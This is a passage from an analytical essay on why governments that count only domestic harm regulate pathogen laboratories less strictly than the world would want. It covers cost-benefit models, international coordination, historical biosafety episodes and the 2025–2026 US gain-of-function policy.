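The government with an h of 4 per cent spends about two-thirds of what would be best for the world. It stops there because the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm at home, even though it would prevent almost $25 of harm worldwide. Stopping early saves the government $322 million and leaves the world with an extra $2.4 billion of expected harm. The government with an h of 0.2 per cent saves $621 million and leaves the world with almost $50 billion of extra expected harm.

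The table also shows that the argument is partly right. Self-interest alone would lead the country with an h of 4 per cent to remove 99.75 per cent of the original risk, and the country with an h of 0.2 per cent to remove 95 per cent. Both would do far better than a laboratory that counted none of the public harm. But the risk they leave is 25 and 500 times what it should be, respectively. So although such a government ignores only the foreign share of the harm, that omission can still make a pandemic much more likely.

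How much more likely a pandemic becomes depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Suppose instead that halving the risk always required doubling the spending. The remaining risk would then exceed the world's optimum by a factor of 1/√h, which is 5 for the country with an h of 4 per cent and about 22 for the country with an h of 0.2 per cent. If a single measure, such as a better building, removed the whole risk for a fixed price, the two governments would often make the choice that is best for the world. With the same starting risk and harm, the first would buy the measure at any price below $40 billion and the second at any price below $2 billion.

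A lower starting risk can make the problem worse for small countries. If the risk began at 1 in 10,000, the best level of spending on precautions for the world as a whole would be $461 million. The government with an h of 4 per cent would spend $139 million, and the one with an h of 0.2 per cent would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent only about 20 cents of harm at home.

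No one has the data to say which curve is realistic for laboratories, where even basic rates of human error are poorly known. Models of other catastrophes face the same uncertainty. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, weighs the cost of prevention against the lives at stake and finds that how much spending is justified depends on how effective it is.

Harm abroad can also return home indirectly, which raises the effective value of h. Climate economists have met this problem when estimating the damage that carbon emissions do to the United States alone. One rough method multiplies the global damage by the country's share of world output. *The Strategic Costs of Carbon Emissions*, an article in Resources for the Future's magazine *Resources*, objects that this leaves out the effects on Americans of migration, lost trade and political instability elsewhere.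 A pandemic that killed millions in other countries would have similar effects. If these effects doubled h from 4 to 8 per cent, the government in the illustration would halve its residual risk to 1 in 80,000, which is still 12.5 times the world's optimum.

### When many countries have laboratories

So far we have assumed that only one country has a laboratory. If several do, each is exposed to accidents in the others, and each government ignores the harm that its own country's accidents cause abroad.

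Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, each with one laboratory that has the costs and starting risk of the previous illustration. Each country would suffer a tenth of the $100 trillion harm from any pandemic, or $10 trillion. If each government counts only its own country's harm, it spends $691 million and reduces the risk from its laboratory to 1 in 100,000. The ten laboratories together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which gives each country an expected loss of about $1 billion. Precautions and expected loss cost each country about $1.69 billion in total. Nine-tenths of the expected loss comes from laboratories that its government does not control.

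Suppose the ten governments agree to make every laboratory as safe as is best for the world as a whole. Each spends $921 million, its laboratory's risk falls to 1 in a million, and its expected loss from all ten laboratories falls to $100 million. The total cost per country is about $1.02 billion. Each government pays $230 million more for precautions but avoids $900 million of expected loss, so it would prefer this outcome even if it counted only its own country's harm.

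The agreement would be hard to keep. If one government secretly returned to its old standard while the other nine complied, it would save $230 million on precautions and add only $90 million to its own expected loss, for a net gain of $140 million. Expected losses would also rise by $90 million in each of the other nine. Every government has this same incentive whatever the others do, so without inspection or penalties the agreement could collapse.

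A government is less tempted to leave precautions to others when a disaster happens only if total precautions fall below some threshold. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (2022) models countries that share a risk of catastrophe from debris in orbit. The model has two stable outcomes in which every country acts alike. In one, no country does anything. In the other, all countries share equally the work of staying clear of the threshold. The second outcome can last if no country has too much to gain by leaving the work to others, because each knows that its withdrawal would cause the catastrophe. Laboratory accidents have no such threshold. Each laboratory adds its own small risk, so one government's neglect makes the total only slightly worse.

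Unequal countries would also disagree about how strict a common standard should be. The same dispute has arisen over the social cost of carbon, the money value that governments put on the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, shows that every country would prefer all countries to use a value higher than the damage it suffers itself, but that some would want this value to be above the global damage and others below it.

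The laboratory model has the same feature. Suppose ten countries have one laboratory each, would suffer different shares of the harm, and must choose a single standard, with each paying for its own precautions. A government with an h of 4 per cent would want each laboratory's risk to be 1 in 400,000, a tenth of the risk it would choose for its own laboratory alone. A government with an h of 17 per cent would want 1 in 1.7 million, which is stricter than the world's optimum, because its country would suffer 17 per cent of the harm but pay only a tenth of the cost. A government with an h of 0.2 per cent would want 1 in 20,000.

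Countries without laboratories have even less influence, because they are exposed to other countries' accidents but have no precautions to offer in exchange. If half of the harm fell on them, an agreement that served only the ten countries with laboratories would reduce the risk only to 1 in 500,000, twice the level that would be best for the world as a whole.

Even without a treaty, a government might also count harm abroad in the hope that others would do the same. Kotchen identifies conditions under which using the global value for carbon is in a country's own interest. The law article *Think Global* defends the American practice, begun in 2010, of using global values when assessing climate rules. One of its arguments is that a country that counts the damage it does to others gives them a reason to count the damage they do to it.

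Governments have made little use of this possibility for laboratories. According to *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the World Health Organization publishes guidance on containment, but countries and researchers must put it into practice themselves. The 2026 US policy encourages a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for it, and CIDRAP reports that the US health department has invited other countries to join the ban. A self-interested government has good reason to issue such an invitation, because its own citizens would be safer if others accepted, although the invitation does not remove the temptation to cheat.

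Countries have also coordinated poorly during pandemics. Konrad and Thum (2021), in *International Policy Externalities in the Pandemic*, found that each country's response to COVID-19 affected others by interrupting supplies, restricting travel and allowing the virus to mutate. They concluded that national policies in a global pandemic are typically worse than coordinated ones would be.

### If strict rules send research abroad

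A country that tightens its rules alone might drive pathogen research to a country with looser ones. Its people would still be exposed to a pandemic from a laboratory that moved, and its government could no longer inspect that laboratory. Most local hazards, such as a toxic factory, stop endangering their former neighbours once they move to another continent.

The government with an h of 4 per cent accepts a risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves an expected loss at home of $100 million. If it imposed the world's ideal standard of 1 in a million and the laboratory stayed, that loss would fall to $4 million. If the laboratory instead moved to a country with an h of 0.2 per cent, which allowed a risk of 1 in 2,000, the first country's expected loss would rise to $2 billion. A chance of relocation of about one in twenty would therefore be enough to cancel the safety benefit of the stricter rule.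 This break-even chance is the same for the world as a whole, because a change in the probability of a pandemic changes expected harm at home and abroad in the same proportion.

Farquhar and colleagues expect such moves to be limited, because many scientists would prefer to stay at leading laboratories. American institutions contributed to about half of the papers that Schuerger and colleagues found, which supports this expectation. A scientist who left the United States might give up colleagues and equipment as well as a grant. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that the leading journals could agree to demand proof of liability insurance before publishing certain papers, a requirement that would apply wherever the author worked. It would not restrain a company or a military laboratory that did not want to publish.

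A government can also require those it funds to follow its rules. Under the American policy, a foreign laboratory that receives federal funds for life-sciences research must meet US biosafety and biosecurity standards, and agencies may not fund such work in countries that the government lists as being of concern. The first rule makes it harder for a federally funded project to escape oversight by moving abroad. The second keeps American money out of laboratories in the listed countries, but the United States also loses the influence that funding would have given it there.

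Researchers can avoid a funding rule without leaving the country by using private money. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funds must report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research they carry out with other money. For institutions that receive no federal funds, the policy only recommends equivalent oversight and warns that not adopting it may affect their chances of funding later.

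The danger of moving a laboratory abroad would depend on the destination. If every government protected its own population as carefully as the model assumes, a laboratory that moved from the country with an h of 4 per cent to one with an h of 17 per cent would face a stricter regulator, which would allow a risk of only 1 in 170,000. The worst destinations would be small countries, where the least harm would fall at home, and countries of any size whose governments neglected even the harm to their own people.

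## Whether harm at home is reason enough for strict oversight

A government that counts only its own people will accept more risk than the world would want, but it may still have good reason to be much stricter than governments are now. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States has such a reason. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and they count only American lives.

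### The calculation for the United States

They begin with a list of measures that the US government could fund for ten years, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. The estimated costs total $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94 per cent of the unrounded sum would go towards countering biological threats.

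In return, they expect the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people to fall by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They work out what that is worth to Americans as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An American's chance of dying if the catastrophe happens | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion | at least 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
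| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, and most of the assumptions behind it are cautious. Shulman and Thornley value a statistical life at about $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, which extends to about $16.5 million and has a main figure of $11.8 million. They discount later benefits at the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office recommends. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

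The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, which they call a low bar. They do not derive the figure from evidence about each measure. Their estimate of the total risk over the decade, 1.85 per cent, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. The package would therefore have to remove about a twentieth of the total risk to achieve the 0.1 points, and about a thirtieth to cover its cost.

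Someone who thought the total risk was thirty times smaller would have to believe the package could remove all of it. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies similar reasoning to the much lower estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Those estimates still justify quite high spending, but only if some measures reduce the risk cheaply enough.

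Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, which would raise the benefit-cost ratio above 5. If they also use the main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio exceeds 20.

### Pandemics the size of COVID-19

Their other argument relies on the record of past pandemics rather than forecasts of an unprecedented disaster. They put the risk of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at 1 per cent a year, because such pandemics have occurred about once a century. Since COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, cutting that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth up to $32 billion a year to Americans.

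On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the biological measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year and would have to remove nearly a fifth of the risk to pay for themselves. Shulman and Thornley think the measures could easily do this. The $16 trillion loss estimate is probably too low, because it was based on 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. At $7 million each, the additional deaths would add about $4 trillion to the loss and $8 billion a year to the value of the same cut in risk.

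This is the stronger of the two arguments. COVID-19 killed fewer than one American in 250, but the harm to Americans alone would justify a large prevention programme.

Laboratory rules can prevent only the pandemics that laboratories would start, whereas wastewater monitoring can detect a new virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. If American laboratories had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, eliminating that chance would be worth $1.6 billion a year to the United States. If the chance were one in a million, eliminating it would be worth $16 million a year.

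### Paying for safety and permitting research

Both arguments are about spending on prevention. When a government refuses to permit an experiment, the main loss is whatever the research would have produced.

Shulman and Thornley's method shows how strictly a government would regulate experiments if it counted only gains and harm at home. A catastrophe of the size they define would kill at least 183 million Americans. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the expected loss would be 183 American lives, or about $1.3 billion at $7 million each. Few experiments could benefit Americans that much. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about $1.3 million, which the value of an ordinary research project might outweigh.

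Harm at home is therefore not reason enough to forbid an experiment if the chance of disaster is extremely small. Experts disagree about that chance. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for transmissible influenza was about 40 million times Fouchier's. A self-interested government would stop the work if it believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but would have little reason to if it believed Fouchier's.

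*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats banning a risky process and paying for pandemic detection as the same kind of choice, with a single variable for the consumption that a society gives up for safety. In practice, the cost of a detection network appears in a budget, but nobody records the value of the discoveries that a ban prevented. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that estimates of safety spending leave out what people forgo because of regulation.

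Shulman and Thornley recommend better training, risk assessment and equipment for laboratories, and do not argue for broad bans. They warn that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people now alive of better consumer goods and cures for diseases. One example they give of a policy that would burden the present generation for the sake of future ones is paying researchers large salaries to do something else, even where a technology poses only a very small risk. Their calculation supports strict safety standards more directly than it supports prohibition.

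### Ord's objections

Shulman and Thornley posted a version of their chapter online in March 2023, and Ord replied with detailed comments. He agreed with much of it but doubted that an ordinary cost-benefit test would secure enough money.

One objection was that the result does not hold for smaller countries. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so it would receive about a fifth of the benefit. Its government also values a statistical life at about £2 million, which Ord took to be about a fifth of the American figure. He concluded that the package would fail the test in Britain by a factor of about 25.

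That factor actually measures how much worse the result is in Britain than in the United States, where the package's benefits exceed its cost by some margin. Although £2 million is about a fifth of the main American value, it is more than a third of the $7 million used in the cautious calculation. On the cautious assumptions, the benefit to Britain would be about $50 billion, or an eighth of the cost, so the package would still clearly fail there, though by less than Ord described. A smaller country could pay for a smaller monitoring network, but that would also do less to reduce the risk to the world.

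Ord also objected that an average can hide measures that are not worth their price. If half of the $400 billion bought three-quarters of the benefit, the first $200 billion would produce about $485 billion of benefit and the second only about $160 billion. The package as a whole would pass, but a government that assessed the two halves separately would fund only the first. Because the package passed so narrowly, Ord expected that testing each part would leave the United States with a notably more modest programme, and Britain with a much more modest one.

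He added that officials usually distrust analyses in which a very large sum depends on a guess. Even if the package passed, they would not treat it as a high priority.

Thornley accepted that a fuller analysis should examine each measure separately. His main defence was that nearly every assumption he and Shulman had made was unfavourable to their conclusion. They had also ignored the benefit of preventing disasters that would kill fewer than five billion people. He thought each measure might plausibly pass by itself under more reasonable assumptions. He then wrote a new paragraph for the chapter with a less conservative benefit-to-cost ratio. On the problem of guesswork, he pointed out that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

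This defence works better for the United States than for Britain. If the American ratio is just over 20, dividing it by Ord's 25 gives a British ratio of about 0.8, so the package would still narrowly fail there. In most other countries, which are smaller than Britain and often poorer, harm at home could justify the cheapest and most effective precautions, but not a programme on the American scale.

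Thornley answered that such countries could join a coalition and share the cost. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would benefit, and that relying on them weakens the case. Thornley offered the Montreal Protocol as grounds for optimism. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, analysis suggested that protecting the ozone layer was worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone, and that it would gain more if others joined. Agreements may be easier to reach when a large country would gain from acting alone.

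### What the foreign share still costs

National self-interest would not justify the $1 trillion measure in Shulman and Thornley's example. The measure would reduce the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points as the package, so it would bring Americans the same $646 billion of benefit, which is less than it would cost.

The same measure would save an expected five million lives worldwide. If every life were valued at $7 million, the discounted benefit would be almost $18 trillion. Even if foreign lives were valued at only a tenth as much, which is roughly what some official methods would imply for poor countries, the benefit would be about $2.4 trillion, more than twice the cost. The United States would gain from a coalition in which other countries paid at least $354 billion of the cost. Without such a coalition, the measure would not go ahead, even though its worldwide benefit would be between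 two and eighteen times its cost.

The example also shows that harm at home can be reason enough for one precaution but not for another of equal value to the world. The United States would pay for the cut in risk by itself if it cost $400 billion, but would need help if it cost $1 trillion. Even at the lower price, a government might hold back if it expected others to pay.

Spending on asteroid defence follows this pattern. The United States and Europe pay for almost all of it, and other countries spend very little. The economist Chevalier (2025) chose it as a comparison in *Existential AI risk* because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, whereas a country that develops a vaccine can give its own citizens the first doses.

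Even the American effort is small by the cost-benefit test. Chevalier generously put its cost at $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the danger. She estimated that this reduced the chance of an impact devastating the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the value per life that Jones used in his estimate for AI.

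Chevalier's method treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill every American, which understates the price per life. Without those smaller asteroids, the price rises to about $1.2 million, still far below the official values. Since the calculation counts only American lives, a lack of concern for foreigners cannot by itself explain the low figure. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

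### Foreigners and future generations

Shulman had discussed the limits of national self-interest in an online exchange in 2020. It concerned an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote under the supervision of the economist Philip Trammell. In Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of an existential catastrophe in any period is

risk = d × C^ε ÷ S^β

where C is everything people produce for consumption, S is everything they produce for safety, and d is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. As people grow richer, each extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, so they become willing to give up more of it for safety. For some plausible values, the risk rises at first and later falls.

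The model assumes that society divides its workers between consumption and safety in the way that best serves people. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, Snodin (2020) agreed that the real world is probably not particularly close to this and suggested reading the model as a "best case" for coordination.

Shulman objected that assuming the world decides collectively removed nearly all of the problem. Such a world would have no nuclear arsenals, and after earlier coronaviruses such as SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19. But even the largest countries are only a small fraction of the world. Politicians care more about their own careers than about the nation, and each voter is a tiny fraction of the people at risk. His objection therefore applied to the neglect of harm at home as well as abroad.

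Trammell agreed that countries coordinate badly, but thought that neglect of the future mattered substantially more. He guessed that if the United States cared about the rest of the world as much as about itself, it would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce the risk. If it still cared only about what happened within its borders, but gave future people the same weight as present ones, it would be willing to pay many factors of ten more.

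His guess about foreigners is reasonable. The United States has about a twenty-fourth of the world's people and about a quarter of its output. Counting harm to people in every country would multiply the total by about 24 if all lives were valued equally, and by about four if lives were valued in proportion to income.

The multiplier for future people could be far larger, but no government could spend in proportion to it. If a thousand future lives were at stake for every present one, Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion would become $646 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. They therefore consider an appeal to future generations a poor guide for democratic governments. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, at a price voters would accept.

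Shulman made a similar point to Trammell. He argued that the danger to people alive today is enough to justify plenty of spending on safety, so good bargains between present governments would secure almost all the benefit. Concern for the distant future might even make such bargains harder, because it raises the value of controlling that future. He recalled that some scientists advocated preventive war while the United States was the only nuclear power, because they feared that totalitarian rule might otherwise last indefinitely.

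The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because one concerns how much risk a policy removes and the other how much remains. In the earlier illustration, a government that counted 4 per cent of the harm removed 99.75 per cent of the risk. Counting future people as well could remove at most the other 0.25 per cent, but it might make that remaining risk a thousand times smaller. This further reduction matters little to people alive today, but a great deal to anyone who gives future lives full weight.

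Trammell and Shulman also disagreed about the most likely causes of catastrophe. Trammell worried less about arms races than about companies and regulators tolerating mistakes in AI or biotechnology for the sake of profit. Shulman thought that violence was the main source of biological danger. He argued that a rational world government would regulate strictly rather than risk everyone's lives for small profits, which would leave rivalry between countries as the main difficulty. Laboratory accidents fit Trammell's description better, since they need no hostile intent. Shulman's argument also assumes that the regulator is rational. The 2024 version of the growth model still makes this assumption, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from the best available.

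Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, described both forms of neglect in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury). Future people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests count only as far as people alive today choose to care about them. Standard discounting gives those interests even less weight. At 5 per cent a year, Leigh observed, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Countries can also free ride on one another's spending on safer laboratories and better surveillance.

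Leigh acknowledged that the first problem assumes people who never come to exist have lost something. Some moral views deny this and hold that extinction is terrible only because of what it does to the living. The second problem does not depend on whether those views are right. He also cited Jones's estimate for AI as evidence that the interests of people now alive can justify very large spending.

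He named a further obstacle that would remain even if all the harm fell on present citizens. When a government's better controls on dangerous pathogens succeed, nothing happens, and it is hard to win votes for that. Voters can see a government respond to a crisis, so politicians gain more from responding to crises than from preventing them.

A self-interested government overseeing laboratories would ignore harm to foreigners and to future generations. Which of these matters more depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Even the worst pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would leave most of humanity alive, and later generations would still be born, so the government's largest omission would be the deaths abroad. If a pandemic could end civilisation, the loss of future people might be a far larger omission.

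## Evidence that oversight responds to danger at home

Two main kinds of evidence support the premise that governments give harm at home its full weight. Under American rules for cost-benefit analysis, officials should count effects on their own population and list effects abroad separately. Governments have also restricted dangerous research several times after an accident or a scare among their own citizens.

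### Whose harm official analysis counts

US federal agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the White House's budget office prescribes the method in Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States". If a regulation would have effects abroad, the agency must report them separately from the main total.

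A government that followed this instruction would count the domestic share of a pandemic's harm in full and leave the foreign share out of its main total, as the three-step argument predicts. Using Klotz's estimate for a laboratory working on transmissible avian influenza, it would put about $7 million of expected harm a year in the main total and the other $157 million in a separate entry. It would also leave out foreign gains, so the instruction would not always make a regulator too lenient.

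Counting only domestic effects can greatly change estimates of damage. In 2017 the first Trump administration began assessing climate rules by the damage carbon dioxide does to the United States rather than to the whole world. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the new estimates were about one-seventh of the old ones.

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. Americans remained the usual focus, but agencies could now include people abroad in the main analysis if harm abroad was a useful guide to harm at home that was hard to measure directly, if it affected national interests such as security and diplomacy, if counting it might encourage other countries to act, or if legal obligations supported counting it. Apart from the legal obligations, these are all reasons a self-interested country could accept. A pandemic would meet several of the conditions,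 because deaths abroad would disrupt American trade and other countries' laboratories endanger Americans.

The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 text.

The circular is good evidence of how American officials are supposed to count harm, but weaker evidence of how they oversee laboratories. It applies to regulations, whereas the main American controls on enhanced-pathogen research have been conditions on grants. Officials can impose these conditions without calculating anyone's expected harm, so the rest of the evidence has to come from their decisions.

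### Cambridge, Birmingham and the funding pause of 2014

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The technique had harmed nobody, but some of the scientists who developed it had warned of possible dangers. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which residents and scientists argued about what might happen if a new organism escaped. In July the city council called a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it.

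In a January 1977 report, a panel of residents concluded that the work could go ahead under the national safety guidelines with some additional safeguards. The panel argued that the pursuit of knowledge did not justify a risk to the public unless an informed public was willing to accept it. In February the council turned the recommendations into law and banned only experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

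Cambridge had about 100,000 people, or one in 40,000 of the world's population. The city's share of the harm from a global pandemic would have been negligible, but each resident would have been in at least as much danger as anyone else. That danger was enough to make the council act before any accident had happened.

The council may even have been too cautious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the national guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as scientists grew more confident that most of the work was safe. The guidelines have lasted, with amendments, for just over 50 years. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research.

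The British government tightened its rules after a woman died of smallpox in 1978. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She caught smallpox in August and died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered. Health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts. An official inquiry criticised the laboratory's safety practices and concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct. A court later cleared the university of a safety offence, and nobody has established how Parker caught the virus.

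Britain already had an advisory group that vetted work with the most dangerous pathogens, but laboratories took part voluntarily. The government had created the group after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and led to two deaths. Regulations made in 1981 required anyone planning to keep or handle listed pathogens to notify the national safety regulator first. They were made under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which protects employees and anyone else their work might endanger.

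The immediate danger was therefore to people in Britain, but concern for their lives was probably not the only reason for stricter control. The last natural case of smallpox had occurred in Somalia in 1977, and an outbreak that spread from Birmingham could have undone worldwide eradication. The World Health Organization was also pressing countries to give up their stocks of the virus, and by 1984 only the United States and the Soviet Union still held any.

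The American funding pause of October 2014 followed a series of incidents in federal laboratories. In June, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff in Atlanta might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. The same month, the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

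The White House referred to the incidents when it announced the pause. It stopped new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such research to stop it voluntarily. NIH later exempted several projects, and the pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process replaced it.

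None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus. Scientists had argued about the H5N1 experiments for almost three years, and the government had added extra review but kept funding them. It stopped the funding within months of accidents in its own buildings, which suggests that visible danger at home influenced officials more than the earlier warnings had.

The pause was still a reasonable response to the accidents. Staff at some of the country's best-equipped laboratories had made serious mistakes, and the same kind of mistake with an enhanced virus could be far more harmful. A government that fully counted harm at home would also have raised its estimate of the risk.

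### The executive order of 2025

The next large change in oversight, the White House order of May 2025, followed a pandemic that had killed more than a million Americans. The order opens with the danger that enhanced-pathogen research poses to "the lives of American citizens". It criticises the previous administration for weak oversight at home and for approving grants for research abroad, including in China. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also presents the order as a way of protecting Americans.

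According to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, Trump justified the order with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but officials believed that a foreign laboratory accident had done enormous harm at home, and their belief is what matters for the argument about incentives.

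The previous administration had already tightened the rules with a 2024 policy that combined two separate systems of review. Universities had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the new order came on 5 May and directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects.

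Both major US parties tightened oversight after COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, placed the 2025 executive order on biological research safety and security in a bipartisan tradition of guarding against biological catastrophe. But in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI also warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans.

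The replacement policy was due by early September 2025 but came more than ten months late. In the meantime, agencies stopped much of the research. An NIH notice of June 2025, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere. Scientists had until 30 June to check their own projects for such work. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) refused applications for this research with due dates after 20 June. The delay left scientists without settled rules, but the suspension continued to protect the public from the work that agencies had identified.

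### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The White House released the US Government policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. It states that dangerous gain-of-function research could "significantly endanger Americans" and that nobody should support it at home or abroad.

The policy lists seven outcomes that can bring research under the ban. Four concern the microbe itself: making it more harmful, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, and recreating an extinct or eradicated one. Two more are weakening immunity or vaccines against the microbe, and enabling it to resist treatment or escape detection. The last is making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

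The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to at least one critical system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The harm could also come from releasing dangerous information.

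This threshold is far below a global pandemic. An outbreak that filled one region's hospitals might meet it, even if it killed few people and never crossed a border. The definition's examples are losses that any government would notice at home, although it does not exclude harm to other countries.

The test specifies no number of deaths, sum of money or probability of an accident, so it is not a calculation of expected harm. The policy does exclude experiments whose dangerous outcome experts think possible but highly unlikely, but this appears to concern the result of the experiment, not the chance of an escape. A footnote adds that officials should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible consequences, but gives no method for doing so.

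A ban of this kind could be stricter than concern for Americans would justify. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe would mean an expected loss to Americans of only about $1.3 million. An official applying the policy might forbid an experiment with that risk because its consequences could be severe, even though a domestic cost-benefit test might allow it.

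The policy allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. A proposal to make such an agent in the laboratory falls under the ordinary rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) drew attention to a related provision, under which the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

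### Review and penalties

If a project might meet the definition, the lead scientist must declare in writing whether it does. A panel of at least five people at the scientist's institution then helps assess the risks and benefits. The panel also writes a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, because the policy does not accept plans for doing such research safely.

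A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the project and makes a recommendation, which the funding agency uses in its decision. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise must include microbiology, ethics, public health, agriculture and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies can supply information. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

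Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the offices choosing a risk are not the ones that bear the consequences when something goes wrong. The review body partly addresses this problem because it will include people who know about epidemics and emergency response. But the agencies that fund the research will set up the body and make the final decision on each grant.

Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institutions can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who knowingly obtain public money by deception.

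These penalties give laboratories strong reasons to be careful, but they could also discourage honest reporting. A scientist who reports an unexpected result will lose the project, while one who hides it risks losing five years of funding. Reporting is in the scientist's interest only if auditors are reasonably likely to discover the result.

### Research abroad

The ban on funding life-sciences research in countries of concern also covers institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. If work in other countries with inadequate oversight could threaten health, safety, the economy or national security, agencies must assess it before deciding whether to fund it.

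The ban on countries of concern covers much more than pandemic risk, because it would rule out a harmless study of crop yields as well as an experiment on a virus. Rivalry and national security explain it better than fear of a laboratory accident does.

The assessment of other foreign research fits concern about a pandemic more closely, since a virus from a poorly run laboratory abroad could reach the United States. The same is true of the policy's call for a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research. That would protect foreigners too, but even a purely self-interested government would want it.

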